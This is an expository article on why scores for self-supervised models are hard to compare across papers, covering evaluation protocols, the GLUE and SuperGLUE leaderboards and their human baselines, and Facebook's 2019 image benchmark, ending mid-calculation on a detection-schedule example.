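# Comparing self-supervised models: fragmented experimental setups and shared leaderboards

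## What a score for a self-supervised model measures

Self-supervised learning trains machine-learning models on data that nobody has labelled. The model learns to predict some part or property of the data itself, such as a missing word in a sentence or a masked patch of a photograph. Because the data supply the correct answers, training sets can be very large. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (Balestriero, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2023) cites an image model, SEER, that learned from one billion images. Researchers call this stage pretraining and the prediction exercise a pretext task. The pretext task is mainly a way to learn a representation, which is the list of numbers into which the model converts each image, sentence or recording. Researchers judge a pretrained model by how well its representation serves downstream tasks, which are labelled tasks such as recognising speech or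 classifying images.

Suppose a developer is building a phone app that names the bird in a photograph. The developer has 5,000 pictures that birdwatchers have labelled with the species, too few to train a large model from scratch, so they download a model pretrained on millions of unlabelled photographs. That model converts a picture into several hundred numbers. To get a species from those numbers, the developer adds a small model called a prediction head (some papers call it a probe). The test is a frozen evaluation if the developer trains only the head on the labelled pictures and keeps the pretrained weights fixed, and fine-tuning if they train the pretrained weights as well.

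The developer also has to split the labelled pictures, usually into three parts. They train the head on the training part, use the validation part to choose settings such as the learning rate (the size of each training step), and compute the score on the test part, which has not been used until then. The data, split, head, tuning and metric together make up the evaluation protocol.

*A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification* (Marks, Knott and colleagues, 2024) describes four common protocols for evaluating image models. The k-nearest-neighbours method trains nothing and gives a new picture the most common label among the training pictures with the most similar representations. Linear probing trains a single linear layer on top of the frozen model. End-to-end fine-tuning trains every weight, and few-shot fine-tuning does the same with only 1% or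 10% of the labels.

### The score as a function of its parts

For a finished predictor f, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write the error on a benchmark as an average over the n examples of the test set:

error(f) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an input, yᵢ its label, and ℓ the metric, which measures the discrepancy between prediction and label. This average is a fair estimate of how f would do on new examples if the test examples had no part in making f, are independent draws from one source, and are numerous enough. The two philosophers argue that even then the score measures performance on one dataset and one learning problem, and that any wider conclusion needs further assumptions.

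With a self-supervised model, f is a compound. The pretrained model, call it φ, is the part that researchers want to assess. The rest is a head that somebody chose, trained and tuned. A score s therefore depends on at least six things:

s = S(φ, D, p, h, b, m)

D is the dataset with its task, p the split, h the head (including the choice between frozen evaluation and fine-tuning), b the tuning budget, or how many settings the researchers tried before reporting the best, and m the metric. Let c stand for everything except the model. One paper publishes S(φ₁, c₁), another publishes S(φ₂, c₂), and the gap between them splits in two:

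S(φ₂, c₂) − S(φ₁, c₁) = [S(φ₂, c₂) − S(φ₂, c₁)] + [S(φ₂, c₁) − S(φ₁, c₁)]

The left-hand bracket is the effect of moving one model from one protocol to the other. The right-hand bracket is the difference between the models under a single protocol, which is what a reader wants to know. But S(φ₂, c₁) appears in neither paper and nobody has measured it, so the reader knows only the sum of the two brackets and can't calculate either one.

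In an invented example, two teams build image models, Heron and Wren, and each team tests both models on bird photographs. The Heron team uses a linear head and tries twenty learning rates for Heron but only one for Wren. The Wren team uses a two-layer head and a different split, and tries twenty learning rates for Wren but only one for Heron. A third group then tests both models on one split, with a linear head and twenty learning rates each.

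| Invented accuracies, in % | Heron | Wren |
|---|---|---|
| Heron team's paper | 81 | 78 |
| Wren team's paper | 85 | 88 |
| Common protocol | 80 | 82 |

Each team reports a win by three points. Comparing the two headline scores, 88 for Wren and 81 for Heron, gives Wren a lead of seven points. Under the common protocol, Wren leads by two. The other five points came from the test conditions, since moving to the common protocol lowers Wren's score by six points and Heron's by one. Wren's two-point lead applies to linear heads on those photographs. Heron might lead with fine-tuning, because the gap between the models can also change with the protocol.

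### Where scores stop being comparable

Published scores come from evaluations that use different tasks, dataset splits, heads, tuning and metrics, and from models that differ in size and pretraining data. A shared benchmark can standardize most of these, but it seldom controls how the models were pretrained.

Tasks are the easiest to standardise, since the organisers only have to name them, but the choice affects the ranking. Marks and colleagues ranked 26 self-supervised image models by fine-tuning them on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and then by fine-tuning them on other datasets. They compared the rankings using rank correlation, which runs from −1 for reversed order to 1 for identical order, with values near 0 when one ranking gives no clue to the other. The correlation with the ImageNet ranking was 0.73 where the new datasets had different categories, and 0.61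 where the categories were the same but the visual style differed. Doing well on ImageNet is thus decent evidence about other photographs and weaker evidence about pictures in another style. As of 2023, Balestriero and colleagues found no standard protocol for testing self-supervised models on two tasks beyond classification, object detection and segmentation (the labelling of every pixel).

Two papers can also name the same dataset and test on different parts of it. *CLOSE* (2026) studies models that describe pictures and sometimes mention objects that are not there. It and the earlier work it compares against each use 500 images from the COCO photo collection, but the two sets share only seven images. *CLOSE* therefore compares each method's improvement over its own starting model and does not rank methods by raw score. This removes part of the problem, provided the size of the improvement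 does not depend on which images are drawn. Samples this small are also noisy. A model with a true accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points on 500 images, and the difference between scores on two separate draws has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so two equally accurate models can differ by two or three points by chance.

A shared recipe doesn't guarantee a shared test set either. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) reran a public benchmark from its official recipe. On one task, their test examples differed from those in the official records because the data-processing software had changed the order of the rows. Benchmark organizers can prevent this mismatch by publishing the exact list of test items or by keeping custody of the items.

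The choice of head can do more than shift scores by a few points. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) reports results for MAE and DINO, two models with the same architecture and pretraining images. MAE learns by reconstructing masked patches, which leaves its information spread over the image's patches, while DINO learns a single summary of the whole image.

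| Accuracy on ImageNet, in % | MAE | DINO |
|---|---|---|
| k-nearest neighbours | 46.1 | 76.1 |
| Linear head | 67.7 | 77.3 |
| Attention head | 75.6 | 77.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 83.6 | 82.8 |

DINO leads MAE by 9.6 points with a linear head, but by only 2.2 with an attention head, which learns how much weight to give each patch. With fine-tuning, MAE leads by 0.8 points. MAE's lead is uncertain because the fine-tuning figures come from the models' original papers, each with its own training settings. The narrowing of DINO's lead is better evidence because one group ran both heads. The number of trainable parameters also rises, from 0.8 million for the linear head to 1.4 million for the attention head and 87 million for fine-tuning.

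Not every paper reports every protocol. According to *Know Your Self-supervised Learning* (2023), a survey of image methods, researchers who train models to tell images apart mostly report linear probing, while those who train models to reconstruct images mostly report fine-tuning. In the papers that Marks and colleagues surveyed, the only classification result for the image model MoCo v2 is from linear probing and the only one for MaskFeat is from fine-tuning, so the two models can't be compared on the same classification protocol.

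Researchers disagree about which protocol is right. According to Balestriero and colleagues, MAE's creators argued that linear probing poorly predicts how a model will do after fine-tuning and misses features that are strong but not linear. Despite the popularity of fine-tuning, Marks and colleagues found that linear probing and nearest neighbours on ImageNet were on average the best predictors of how models rank on other datasets. They also traced much of the contrast between the two families of methods to architecture, because newer reconstruction methods tend to use newer networks. But architecture cannot explain the reversal between MAE and DINO, because both use the same one. A benchmark that uses one head for every model favours the models that suit that head.

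Tuning is harder for readers to see. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) reports the best result among 25 training settings for each of four kinds of frozen probe. This is reasonable, and the study puts rival models through the same procedure. But the best of 25 attempts can't be lower than the best of the first five, so these scores aren't fairly comparable with those from a paper that tried only five. Marks and colleagues call published scores "confounded" by such choices, and in their own comparison they gave every model one typical configuration per protocol. A benchmark can do the same, or limit the number of settings tried for each model.

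One metric name can cover several formulas. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text, so lower is better. To compute it, a program divides the model's total loss on the text by a count of units and takes the exponential. Some programs count words, while others count tokens, the word fragments that the model reads. Batzner and colleagues computed both versions from the same total loss. Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, scored 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word, while OPT-6.7B, an older model, scored 10.86 and 12.29. A reader who took Llama's per-word score from one paper and OPT's per-token score from another would see a gap of about 2, although the gap is more than 5 when both are scored per token. Scoring every model with the same script removes this ambiguity.

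Organisers normally leave pretraining up to entrants, so the submitted models differ in training data and size. The first models on SUPERB, a leaderboard for speech, ranged from 1.84 million to 317 million parameters and from 50 to 60,000 hours of pretraining audio. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, tested how much such differences can distort a conclusion. Self-supervised image models had trailed CLIP, a method that learns from images with their captions, at answering questions about pictures, and many researchers attributed this to the missing captions. But CLIP models had usually trained on billions of web images, and the self-supervised ones on far fewer. Fan and colleagues trained both kinds on the same two billion images, at sizes from one to seven billion parameters. From five billion parameters upwards, the self-supervised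 models did better on average. CLIP kept an advantage at smaller sizes, so the earlier gap was due partly to training data and partly to model size.

The harm this freedom does depends on what one wants to learn. The developer of the bird app wants the best model available for download and can find it in a ranking of finished models, however they were made. A researcher who wants to know whether one pretext task is better than another needs models of equal size trained on equal data, which few leaderboards include. The same freedom also allows contamination, the presence of test data or close copies of it in a model's training data. Contamination violates the condition that the test data had no part in making the predictor.

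### Four kinds of shared evaluation

People use "benchmark" and "leaderboard" almost interchangeably, and Freiesleben and Zezulka count a public leaderboard as one of the four components of a benchmark, along with the learning problem, the split dataset and the metric. Separating the two terms helps when judging whether results are comparable. In the narrower sense, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, data and metrics that many groups can use. The US defence research agency DARPA made the use of such benchmarks standard in the late 1980s. Two groups that each run the same benchmark themselves may still choose different heads and tuning budgets.

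An evaluation toolkit, or harness, is software that runs the protocol from input to final metric. It fixes the details that a written description leaves out, as long as everyone uses the same version of the same toolkit. In practice, there are several toolkits with incompatible result formats, and their records are often incomplete. Batzner and colleagues collected results in 31 formats and found that, averaged over the formats, 77% of records identified the metric and 3% gave the model's parameter count.

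A leaderboard that accepts submissions is a public table whose organisers score or check the entries under stated rules. They can keep a hidden test set, whose data or labels participants cannot see, and require every entry to use the same head. This is the strongest of the arrangements because the same people control c for every row.

A table compiled from published papers can look just like a shared leaderboard, but its results may not share a protocol. The best known was Papers with Code, which had about 1,500 leaderboards according to Coursera and which Meta retired in July 2025. It filed results by task, dataset and metric, according to *Papers With Code alternative* (2026), a page by its competitor CodeSOTA. Those labels cover D and m in the formula above but leave out the head, the tuning budget and often the split, so neighbouring rows could come from different protocols. In *Relaunching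 PapersWithCode with new features*, Niels (2026) announced a revival of the site from within Hugging Face, with about 3,000 results so far and an AI system that adds evaluation results from newly submitted papers. The table of robot models in *vla-eval* (2026) also takes its figures from published papers without independently verifying them. Such tables quickly show who has claimed what, but a difference between two of their rows is still the sum of two brackets.

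## GLUE: one set of tasks for language models

Researchers in language processing ran into incompatible evaluations early. By 2017, several groups were building sentence encoders, models that turn a sentence into a single vector (a list of numbers), and wanted to show that the same vector could be useful for many tasks. They usually relied on frozen evaluation. *Supervised Learning of Universal Sentence Representations from Natural Language Inference Data* (2017), for example, used vectors from an encoder called InferSent as inputs for 12 downstream tasks, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative. For the classification tasks, it trained only a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on top of the vectors.

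Groups mostly agreed on the tasks but not on the rest of the protocol. Conneau and Kiela (2018) pointed out in *SentEval* that each group preprocessed the text in its own way and chose its own classifier and settings, and that many datasets were small enough for such details to change the outcome. They compared two collections of pretrained word vectors, GloVe and fastText, on TREC, a task of sorting about 6,000 questions by type. GloVe trailed fastText by 0.4 points both with a logistic regression as the classifier (83.0% against 83.4%) and with a small neural network (85.2% against 85.6%). A reader who found GloVe's neural-network score in one paper and fastText's logistic-regression score in another would think that GloVe led by 1.8 points.

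Conneau and Kiela's remedy, SentEval, is a toolkit that downloads and preprocesses the datasets and trains a standard classifier, mostly with fixed settings. A researcher only has to supply a function that turns sentences into vectors. Researchers still ran the tests themselves and had the test answers on their own computers.

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) objected in *GLUE* that SentEval could test only models that reduce each sentence to a separate vector. This excluded the best systems for translation and question answering, which compared texts word by word. Wang and colleagues also considered SentEval's tasks too similar and too easy, because many were about sentiment and models had nearly solved others, including TREC.

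*The Natural Language Decathlon* (McCann, Keskar and colleagues, 2018) introduced a far more ambitious benchmark, decaNLP, which recast ten tasks, including translation, summarisation and writing database queries, as question answering. A system receives a passage and a question, such as a request for the German translation, and has to produce the answer. The ten task scores add up to a total between 0 and 1,000, and the best baseline reached 571.7. Wang and colleagues wrote that decaNLP lacked a leaderboard, though McCann and colleagues had announced one. Wang's group objected mainly that decaNLP rewarded progress towards treating all of language understanding as question answering, while they wanted to compare the kinds of methods already in use.

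### Nine tasks and one average

GLUE, the General Language Understanding Evaluation, consists of nine English tasks built from existing datasets. Three of them involve deciding whether one sentence entails another, meaning that the second must be true whenever the first is.

| Task | What the system decides | Training examples | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is this sentence grammatical? | 8,500 | Matthews correlation |
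| SST-2 | Is this film-review sentence positive? | 67,000 | accuracy |
| MRPC | Do two news sentences mean the same? | 3,700 | accuracy and F1 |
| STS-B | How similar are two sentences? | 7,000 | two correlations |
| QQP | Do two questions from the website Quora mean the same? | 364,000 | accuracy and F1 |
| MNLI | Does one sentence entail another, contradict it, or neither? | 393,000 | accuracy on two test sets |
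| QNLI | Does this Wikipedia sentence answer the question? | 105,000 | accuracy |
| RTE | Does one sentence entail another? | 2,500 | accuracy |
| WNLI | Does the sentence entail a copy with its pronoun replaced by this noun? | 634 | accuracy |

Wang and colleagues deliberately included the small training sets. They expected a model trained from scratch on 634 or 2,500 examples to do badly, which would favour models that had already learned about English from other data.

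To enter, a team ran its system on the test items and uploaded the predictions to the GLUE website, which scored them. The organisers withheld the test labels, though those for every task except CoLA, QQP, MNLI and WNLI had previously been public in some form. They also limited users to two submissions a day to prevent tuning on the test set by trial and error.

The website showed a score for each task and ranked the systems by an unweighted average:

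GLUE score = (1/9) · Σ mₜ

Here mₜ is the score on task t, or the mean of the two scores if the task has two metrics. Because all tasks have equal weight, each item in a small test set affects the GLUE score much more than each item in a large one. One more correct answer among WNLI's 146 items raises the GLUE score by about 0.08 points, while one more among QQP's 391,000 raises it by less than a thousandth of a point.

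Alongside the nine tasks, Wang and colleagues wrote a diagnostic set of 1,100 entailment examples and tagged each with the linguistic phenomena it tests. One pair about double negation is "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" and "I have never seen a hummingbird". The second sentence entails the first, but not vice versa.

The GLUE paper asks people not to use its diagnostic set as a benchmark. The examples were picked by hand to cover certain phenomena, and entailment questions have no natural distribution from which to draw a fair sample, so a score on the set doesn't estimate performance in any application. The paper recommends the set for analysing errors and for comparing models with each other, but not for comparing one category of phenomena with another. The paper's best baseline, trained on all the tasks together, had a GLUE score of 70.0, against 66.5 for the same architecture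 trained on each task separately. On the diagnostic set, however, separate training did better, by 28 to 22 on a scale where human annotators averaged 80.

### Averaging unlike metrics

GLUE's average combines numbers that behave differently. Accuracy is the share of correct answers. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the system's "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of true "yes" cases that it finds). The Matthews correlation, which GLUE uses for CoLA, is computed from the counts of true and false positives and negatives:

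MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)]

The Matthews correlation is 1 for perfect answers and about 0 for uninformed guesses. About 70% of CoLA's sentences are acceptable, so a system that accepts everything has an accuracy of about 70% but a Matthews correlation of 0. That is a good reason to prefer the Matthews correlation for this task, but the metric also makes differences between systems look larger. *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (2018), the paper that introduced CoLA, reports both metrics for the same predictions. The best model has an accuracy of 77.2% and the average human annotator has 85.0%, a gap of about 8 points. Their Matthews correlations, multiplied by 100 as on GLUE, are 34.1 and 64.4, a gap of about 30.

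This stretching probably determined a ranking among GLUE's baselines. One of them was a recurrent network, trained separately for each task, that used word representations from the pretrained language model ELMo. Another was GenSen, a frozen sentence encoder with a small classifier for each task.

| | Network with ELMo | GenSen |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA (Matthews × 100) | 35.0 | 7.7 |
| Mean of the other eight tasks | 70.5 | 73.5 |
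| GLUE score | 66.5 | 66.2 |

GenSen leads by a total of about 24 points on the other eight tasks, but the ELMo network's 27-point lead on CoLA outweighs this. If GLUE had scored CoLA by accuracy, GenSen would have ranked higher unless the ELMo network's accuracy was more than 24 points above GenSen's. A gap that large is unlikely, because accepting every sentence already gives an accuracy of about 70%, but Wang and colleagues did not publish the accuracies.

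Adding up decaNLP's ten scores ranks systems in the same order as averaging them, so a point of translation quality counts as much as a point of accuracy. McCann and colleagues nevertheless argued that adding the scores avoids the problem of weighting.

Even a small change to the formula can change the scores people quote. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, had an official GLUE score of 80.5, against 72.8 for OpenAI's GPT. *BERT* (2018), the paper that introduced the model, also reports averages of 82.1 and 75.1, which leave out WNLI, count MNLI's two test sets as separate tasks and use only one metric per task. BERT's lead is 7.7 points by the official formula and 7.0 by the paper's.

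### What entrants could vary

GLUE fixed the data, the split and the metrics but let entrants choose the pretrained model, the head and the tuning budget. Any system that could handle single sentences and sentence pairs was eligible, regardless of its architecture, size or training text. Teams could fine-tune the pretrained model or freeze it, combine several models into an ensemble, and add labelled data. Wang and colleagues themselves recommended an extra set of 550,000 labelled entailment examples. A higher rank therefore showed that one finished system predicted the labels for the nine tasks better than another, but not which of the team's choices was responsible.

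GPT learned to predict each word from the words before it, while BERT learned to fill in masked words from the text on both sides. The BERT that scored 80.5 was also larger, with 340 million parameters, and was pretrained on more text than GPT. A smaller BERT had 110 million parameters and nearly the same architecture as GPT. By the BERT paper's own average, GPT scored 75.1, the small BERT 79.6 and the large one 82.1, so 2.5 of the 7.0 points came from moving to the larger model.

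To isolate the effect of the pretraining task, the BERT paper compares a left-to-right model with one trained to fill in masked words, using the same data, size and fine-tuning recipe for both. On validation data, the masked version led by 0.5 points on SST-2, 1.8 on MNLI and 9.0 on MRPC. This controlled experiment is good evidence that the pretraining task mattered, but the GLUE leaderboard did not require it. GLUE did help by supplying tasks whose scores readers already knew how to interpret.

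Fine-tuning the same pretrained model can also give different scores by chance, because each run starts the new head from random weights and shuffles the examples. Training the large BERT model was sometimes unstable on small datasets, so its creators ran several restarts and kept the one that did best on validation data. In *Linguistic Analysis of Pretrained Sentence Encoders with Acceptability Judgments* (2019), five of 20 fine-tuning runs of BERT on CoLA failed completely, with a Matthews correlation of 0. The other 15 averaged 58.2, and the best reached 62.2. That four-point difference adds 0.44 points to the GLUE score, close to the gap between the first and sixth systems on the leaderboard in May 2021 (90.8 and 90.3).

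### Past the human baseline in about a year

When GLUE was released, the best baseline scored 70.0, which left plenty of room for improvement. Within a year, teams achieved most of that improvement by fine-tuning pretrained models on each task.

| Date | System | GLUE score |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Best baseline at launch | 70.0 |
| 2018 | GPT | 72.8 |
| October 2018 | BERT | 80.5 |
| 24 May 2019 | BigBird, a version of BERT fine-tuned on several tasks at once | 83.9 |
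| May 2019 | Human estimate | 87.1 |
| Early July 2019 | XLNet | 88.4 |

The human score of 87.1 comes from *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019). Nangia and Bowman gave crowdworkers 20 practice examples for each task, then had five workers label each of up to 500 test items. They took the majority vote as the human answer, so the score is for a panel of five lightly trained people, not an individual.

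Nangia and Bowman called the human estimate conservative, with good reason. On QQP, the panel scored more than 12 F1 points below BERT, but the workers had seen 20 examples while BERT had seen 364,000. Nangia and Bowman also found it hard to write concise instructions that matched the dataset's labels. On items where all five workers agreed, the human score rose to 93.7, while BERT's rose only to 83.5. When Nangia and Bowman fine-tuned BERT on at most 500 examples per task, its GLUE score fell to 68.5. XLNet beat the panel with a score of 88.4, but it could use the full training sets, while the workers had learned each task from a few examples.

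A dispute over WNLI shows how hard it can be to tell a difficult task from a faulty one. In May 2019 no system on the leaderboard beat the 65.1% that comes from always giving the most common answer. BERT's creators called the dataset problematic and left it out of their average. Nangia and Bowman replied that people scored 95.9%, and that the task exposed a real weakness in models that had only 634 training pairs. Later evidence supported both sides. The organisers explained that sentences from the training set often reappeared in the validation set with the opposite answer, so a model that memorised its training data could do worse than chance on the validation set. But other groups soon reached 90.4% by generating more training data.

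GLUE's organisers also replaced QNLI after finding a shortcut that made it easier than they had intended, and BERT scored 1.6 points higher on the new version. Nangia and Bowman's comparison uses BigBird's score on the new version, but BERT's and the human panel's scores on the old one.

### SuperGLUE

A benchmark is saturated when the leading systems score so close to its ceiling that their scores no longer distinguish them. In *SuperGLUE*, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) declared GLUE no longer suitable for measuring progress and offered a successor. They asked other researchers for tasks and received about 30 proposals. They ran BERT and human baselines on the candidates and dropped those that were too easy for BERT or too hard for people without long training. This selection partly explains the large initial gap between model and human scores on SuperGLUE.

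The eight remaining tasks include the two hardest from GLUE, one of them in a new form, and add question answering over whole paragraphs. Three have fewer than 600 training examples. The organisers tightened the rules, allowing at most six submissions a month and banning systems from sharing information between test items. They also required everyone to use the copies of the datasets they provided, because other public versions had different splits. They still allowed any method. BERT scored 69.0, or 71.5 with extra training on related data, and the human baseline was 89.8.

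That gap closed in about 19 months. *DeBERTa* (2020) describes a Microsoft model with 1.5 billion parameters that scored 89.9 on 29 December 2020, making it the first single model to pass the human baseline. By 6 January 2021, an ensemble of DeBERTa models led the leaderboard with 90.3, ahead of a system based on Google's 11-billion-parameter T5, which scored 90.2.

Microsoft announced that its model had surpassed human performance on the average score. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) cautioned that this did not mean AI had passed people on every task. The human baseline was still ahead on five of the eight tasks. The ensemble's overall lead of half a point depends on a single task, MultiRC, in which a system reads a paragraph and marks each of several candidate answers as true or false.

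| | Human baseline | DeBERTa ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| MultiRC (mean of F1 and exact match) | 66.9 | 76.0 |
| Mean of the other seven tasks | 93.1 | 92.3 |
| SuperGLUE score | 89.8 | 90.3 |

The human result on MultiRC, the one task that put the models ahead, also comes from only part of the test set the models were tested on, so people and models did not answer the same items. DeBERTa's creators conceded more broadly that people can handle a new task with little or no demonstration, and that their model was "by no means" at that level.

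### Criticism and replies

*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) criticises the human baselines. The human figures for four SuperGLUE tasks came from earlier papers, and SuperGLUE's organisers measured the rest. The critique describes estimates based on 100 test items, with a majority vote of five workers. At an accuracy of 90%, a sample of 100 has a standard error of 3 points. If all eight tasks had such samples, the standard error of the average would be about one point, which is more than DeBERTa's lead. The claim of superhuman performance was therefore weak even by the benchmark's own measure. The objection applies less to comparisons between models, because they were all scored on the full test sets.

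Other critics objected to the use of a simple average. Wang and colleagues had acknowledged in *SuperGLUE* that they weighted the tasks equally because they had no fair criterion for weighting them differently. Shavrina and Malykh (2021), in *How not to Lie with a Benchmark*, proposed the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n scores) or the harmonic mean, both of which penalise a single low score more than the ordinary mean does. They calculated that under the geometric mean, humans return to first place on SuperGLUE, with 88.7 against 87.6 for DeBERTa.

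However, that reversal comes from the choice of columns, not the kind of mean. Shavrina and Malykh averaged ten columns, the eight tasks plus two diagnostic sets that the official score leaves out. On those ten, people also lead on the ordinary mean, by 89.4 to 88.3. On the official eight, DeBERTa leads on all three kinds of mean, with 89.9 to 89.1 on the geometric mean. Their complaint that the average mixes unlike metrics still stands, but their re-ranking is better evidence that the choice of tasks can determine the order.

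Bowman and Dahl (2021) made a more general criticism in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* Bowman had helped create both GLUE and SuperGLUE, but he and Dahl called evaluation for many language-understanding tasks "broken". They said unreliable and biased systems scored so highly that researchers who built better ones had little room to show the improvement. Some researchers had responded by collecting test items that current models get wrong. Bowman and Dahl rejected this remedy because such items guarantee low scores but obscure the abilities that a benchmark should measure. They asked instead for larger and better-designed datasets, more reliable labels and more attention to social bias.

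Wang and colleagues, who organised GLUE, reasonably defended it in *SuperGLUE* by citing the amount and quality of research it had prompted. They also pointed to RTE, where accuracy had risen from about 56%, close to guessing, to 86.3%. That gain is far too large to be explained by averaging or random restarts. GLUE scores were enough to distinguish BERT from the systems of 2017, but not the first-ranked system of 2021 from the sixth.

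### From fine-tuning to prompting

GLUE and SuperGLUE are now mainly of historical interest. Both were designed for models that had been fine-tuned on thousands of labelled examples before testing. Large language model developers have mostly stopped fine-tuning models for evaluation. Instead, they describe the task in a prompt, sometimes with a few solved examples, and they use newer, harder sets of questions.

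Some researchers kept SuperGLUE's tasks and changed the procedure. *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (2024) tests DeBERTa with the prompts OpenAI used for GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. With one solved example in the prompt, DeBERTa averaged 68.4 and GPT-3 68.9. A fine-tuned DeBERTa scores more than 20 points higher on the same benchmark.

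## Image models: the 2019 Facebook benchmark and VISSL

When GLUE opened in 2018, researchers who built self-supervised image models had no common test. New pretext tasks came out every year, and their creators often tested them in their own way. Goyal, Mahajan and colleagues at Facebook AI Research (FAIR) ran into this problem when they compared their models with earlier ones. In *Scaling and Benchmarking Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2019), they reported that previous papers had cropped and preprocessed test images differently, rescaled the pretrained weights or fine-tuned for longer, and that these choices affected the final scores.

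All of these choices come after pretraining, so a gain from them does not show that the pretext task is better. Some groups classify only the centre of a test image, for example, while others average the predictions for ten crops of it, which usually raises accuracy. Weight rescaling adjusts the layers of a pretrained network before fine-tuning so that they learn at similar speeds. Goyal and colleagues thank three researchers who developed earlier methods for helping them understand the experimental set-ups, which suggests that the published descriptions lacked some of the necessary detail.

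Goyal and colleagues also tried to compare results for AlexNet, a small older network, after fine-tuning on VOC07, a set of photographs with 20 kinds of object. Five scores from earlier papers range from 65.3 to 72.9, while their own six self-supervised models score between 58.5 and 66.7. Four of the earlier results involved weight rescaling, and the fifth involved a different training schedule. In one case they could not work out the exact procedure. The older methods may well have been better, but readers can't tell from these scores by how much.

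### Nine tasks and mostly frozen networks

Goyal and colleagues proposed a suite of nine tasks with a fixed procedure for each. They started from the principle that a good representation transfers to many different tasks with limited supervision and fine-tuning.

| Kind of task | Datasets | Parts that learn from the labels or rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | Places205, VOC07, COCO2014 | linear classifier |
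| Classification with few labels | VOC07, Places205 | linear classifier |
| Object detection | VOC07, VOC07+12 | last stage of the network and detection head |
| Surface normals (which way each surface faces) | NYUv2 | last stage of the network and prediction head |
| Navigation by a simulated agent | Gibson | the agent's policy |

"Limited supervision" refers mainly to the second row, where the classifier is trained on at most 96 positive examples per category for VOC07 and 128 for Places205. "Limited fine-tuning" means that most or all of the pretrained weights stay fixed. Goyal and colleagues argued that fine-tuning every weight tests the optimisation method and how good a starting point the network is for further training, as well as the representation.

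Most groups train the linear classifier by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps and needs a learning rate and a schedule for lowering it. Goyal and colleagues found that these settings could change the results significantly. On the smaller datasets they therefore used a linear support vector machine, a classifier for which they had a more robust training algorithm. They chose its one main setting from 26 values by cross-validation on the training data. On Places205, which has two million images, they kept gradient descent and copied an earlier paper's recipe exactly so that they could compare their scores with published ones.

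Which method scores higher can also depend on the layer that the features come from. The group studied two pretext tasks: Jigsaw, in which the network sees nine shuffled patches of a picture and has to identify the shuffle, and Colorization, in which it predicts the colours of a greyscale picture. They used each task to pretrain a ResNet-50, a standard medium-sized network, on the same ImageNet images. On Places205, Jigsaw leads by 3.7 points with features from the fourth stage (41.2% against 37.5%) but trails by 0.4 points with features from the fifth. The suite reports results for every stage, so readers can see such reversals.

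The suite omits the most popular test of the time, a linear classifier on ImageNet, for two reasons. The usual baseline is a network trained on ImageNet's labels, so testing it on ImageNet doesn't show whether its features generalise. Most self-supervised models were also pretrained on ImageNet's images, so the linear classifier would be trained on the same images.

Goyal and colleagues found evidence that the source of the pretraining images matters. They pretrained Jigsaw networks on ImageNet, which mostly shows single objects, and on samples from YFCC, a larger photo collection that mostly shows scenes. On VOC07, also a dataset of objects, pretraining on 14 million ImageNet images worked as well as pretraining on 100 million from YFCC. On Places205, a dataset of scenes, one million YFCC images worked as well as 14 million from ImageNet.

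In *The Hidden Uniform Cluster Prior in Self-Supervised Learning*, Assran, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) later found another way ImageNet favours some methods. ImageNet has roughly equal numbers of pictures per category, and several popular methods depend on that balance. When they filled each training batch with pictures from only a few categories, the ImageNet accuracy of two such methods, MSN and VICReg, fell by 17.7 points, while that of MAE fell by 0.1. Such batches are extreme, but ordinary photo collections are also uneven, so a ranking of methods pretrained on ImageNet may not hold for other pictures.

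The nine tasks gave a more varied picture than ImageNet alone could have. The table compares ResNet-50 networks, and its two classification rows show the result from each model's best stage. The metric for VOC07 is mean average precision, which measures how well a model ranks correct answers above wrong ones, averaged over the categories.

| | Supervised on ImageNet, 1.3 million images | Jigsaw, same images | Best Jigsaw, 14 or 100 million images |
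|---|---|---|---|
| VOC07 classification (mean average precision) | 88.0 | 64.5 | 71.9 |
| Places205 classification (% correct) | 52.5 | 41.2 | 44.8 |
| VOC07+12 detection (mean average precision) | 75.8 | 64.7 | 73.0 |
| Surface normals (% of pixels within 11.25°) | 36.1 | 41.2 | 44.6 |

Self-supervised features did clearly worse than supervised ImageNet features on classification, came close on detection with ten times as many training images, and did better on surface normals. The surface-normal result is less impressive because the supervised ImageNet features were a weak baseline for that task. A network that started from random weights reached 37.9, though all its layers were trained, and for longer. A network supervised on Places205 reached 41.8, slightly more than Jigsaw trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images. Goyal and colleagues reported the best test-set result for surface normals,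 so the absolute figures are probably somewhat high.

### A longer schedule reverses a ranking

The detection results are an unusually clear example of how the protocol can determine which model ranks first. Goyal and colleagues trained detectors on VOC07+12, which combines the 2007 and 2012 editions of the VOC dataset, and froze all but the last stage of the pretrained network. They trained every model for 80,000 steps instead of the detection software's default 55,000, and also ran the supervised baseline on the default schedule.

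| Mean average precision on VOC07+12 | Default schedule | Longer schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised on ImageNet | 71.4 | 75.8 |
| Jigsaw on ImageNet-22k (14 million images) | not measured | 73.0 |

Suppose that one paper had published the supervised score with the default schedule and another the Jigsaw score with the longer one. Readers would have concluded that self-supervision had overtaken supervision by 1.6 points. On equal schedules it is 2.8 points behind. Because one group ran the supervised model both ways, the apparent lead can be separated into its two parts:

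73.0 − 71.4 = (75.8 − 71.4) + (73.0 − 75.8) = 4.4 − 2.8

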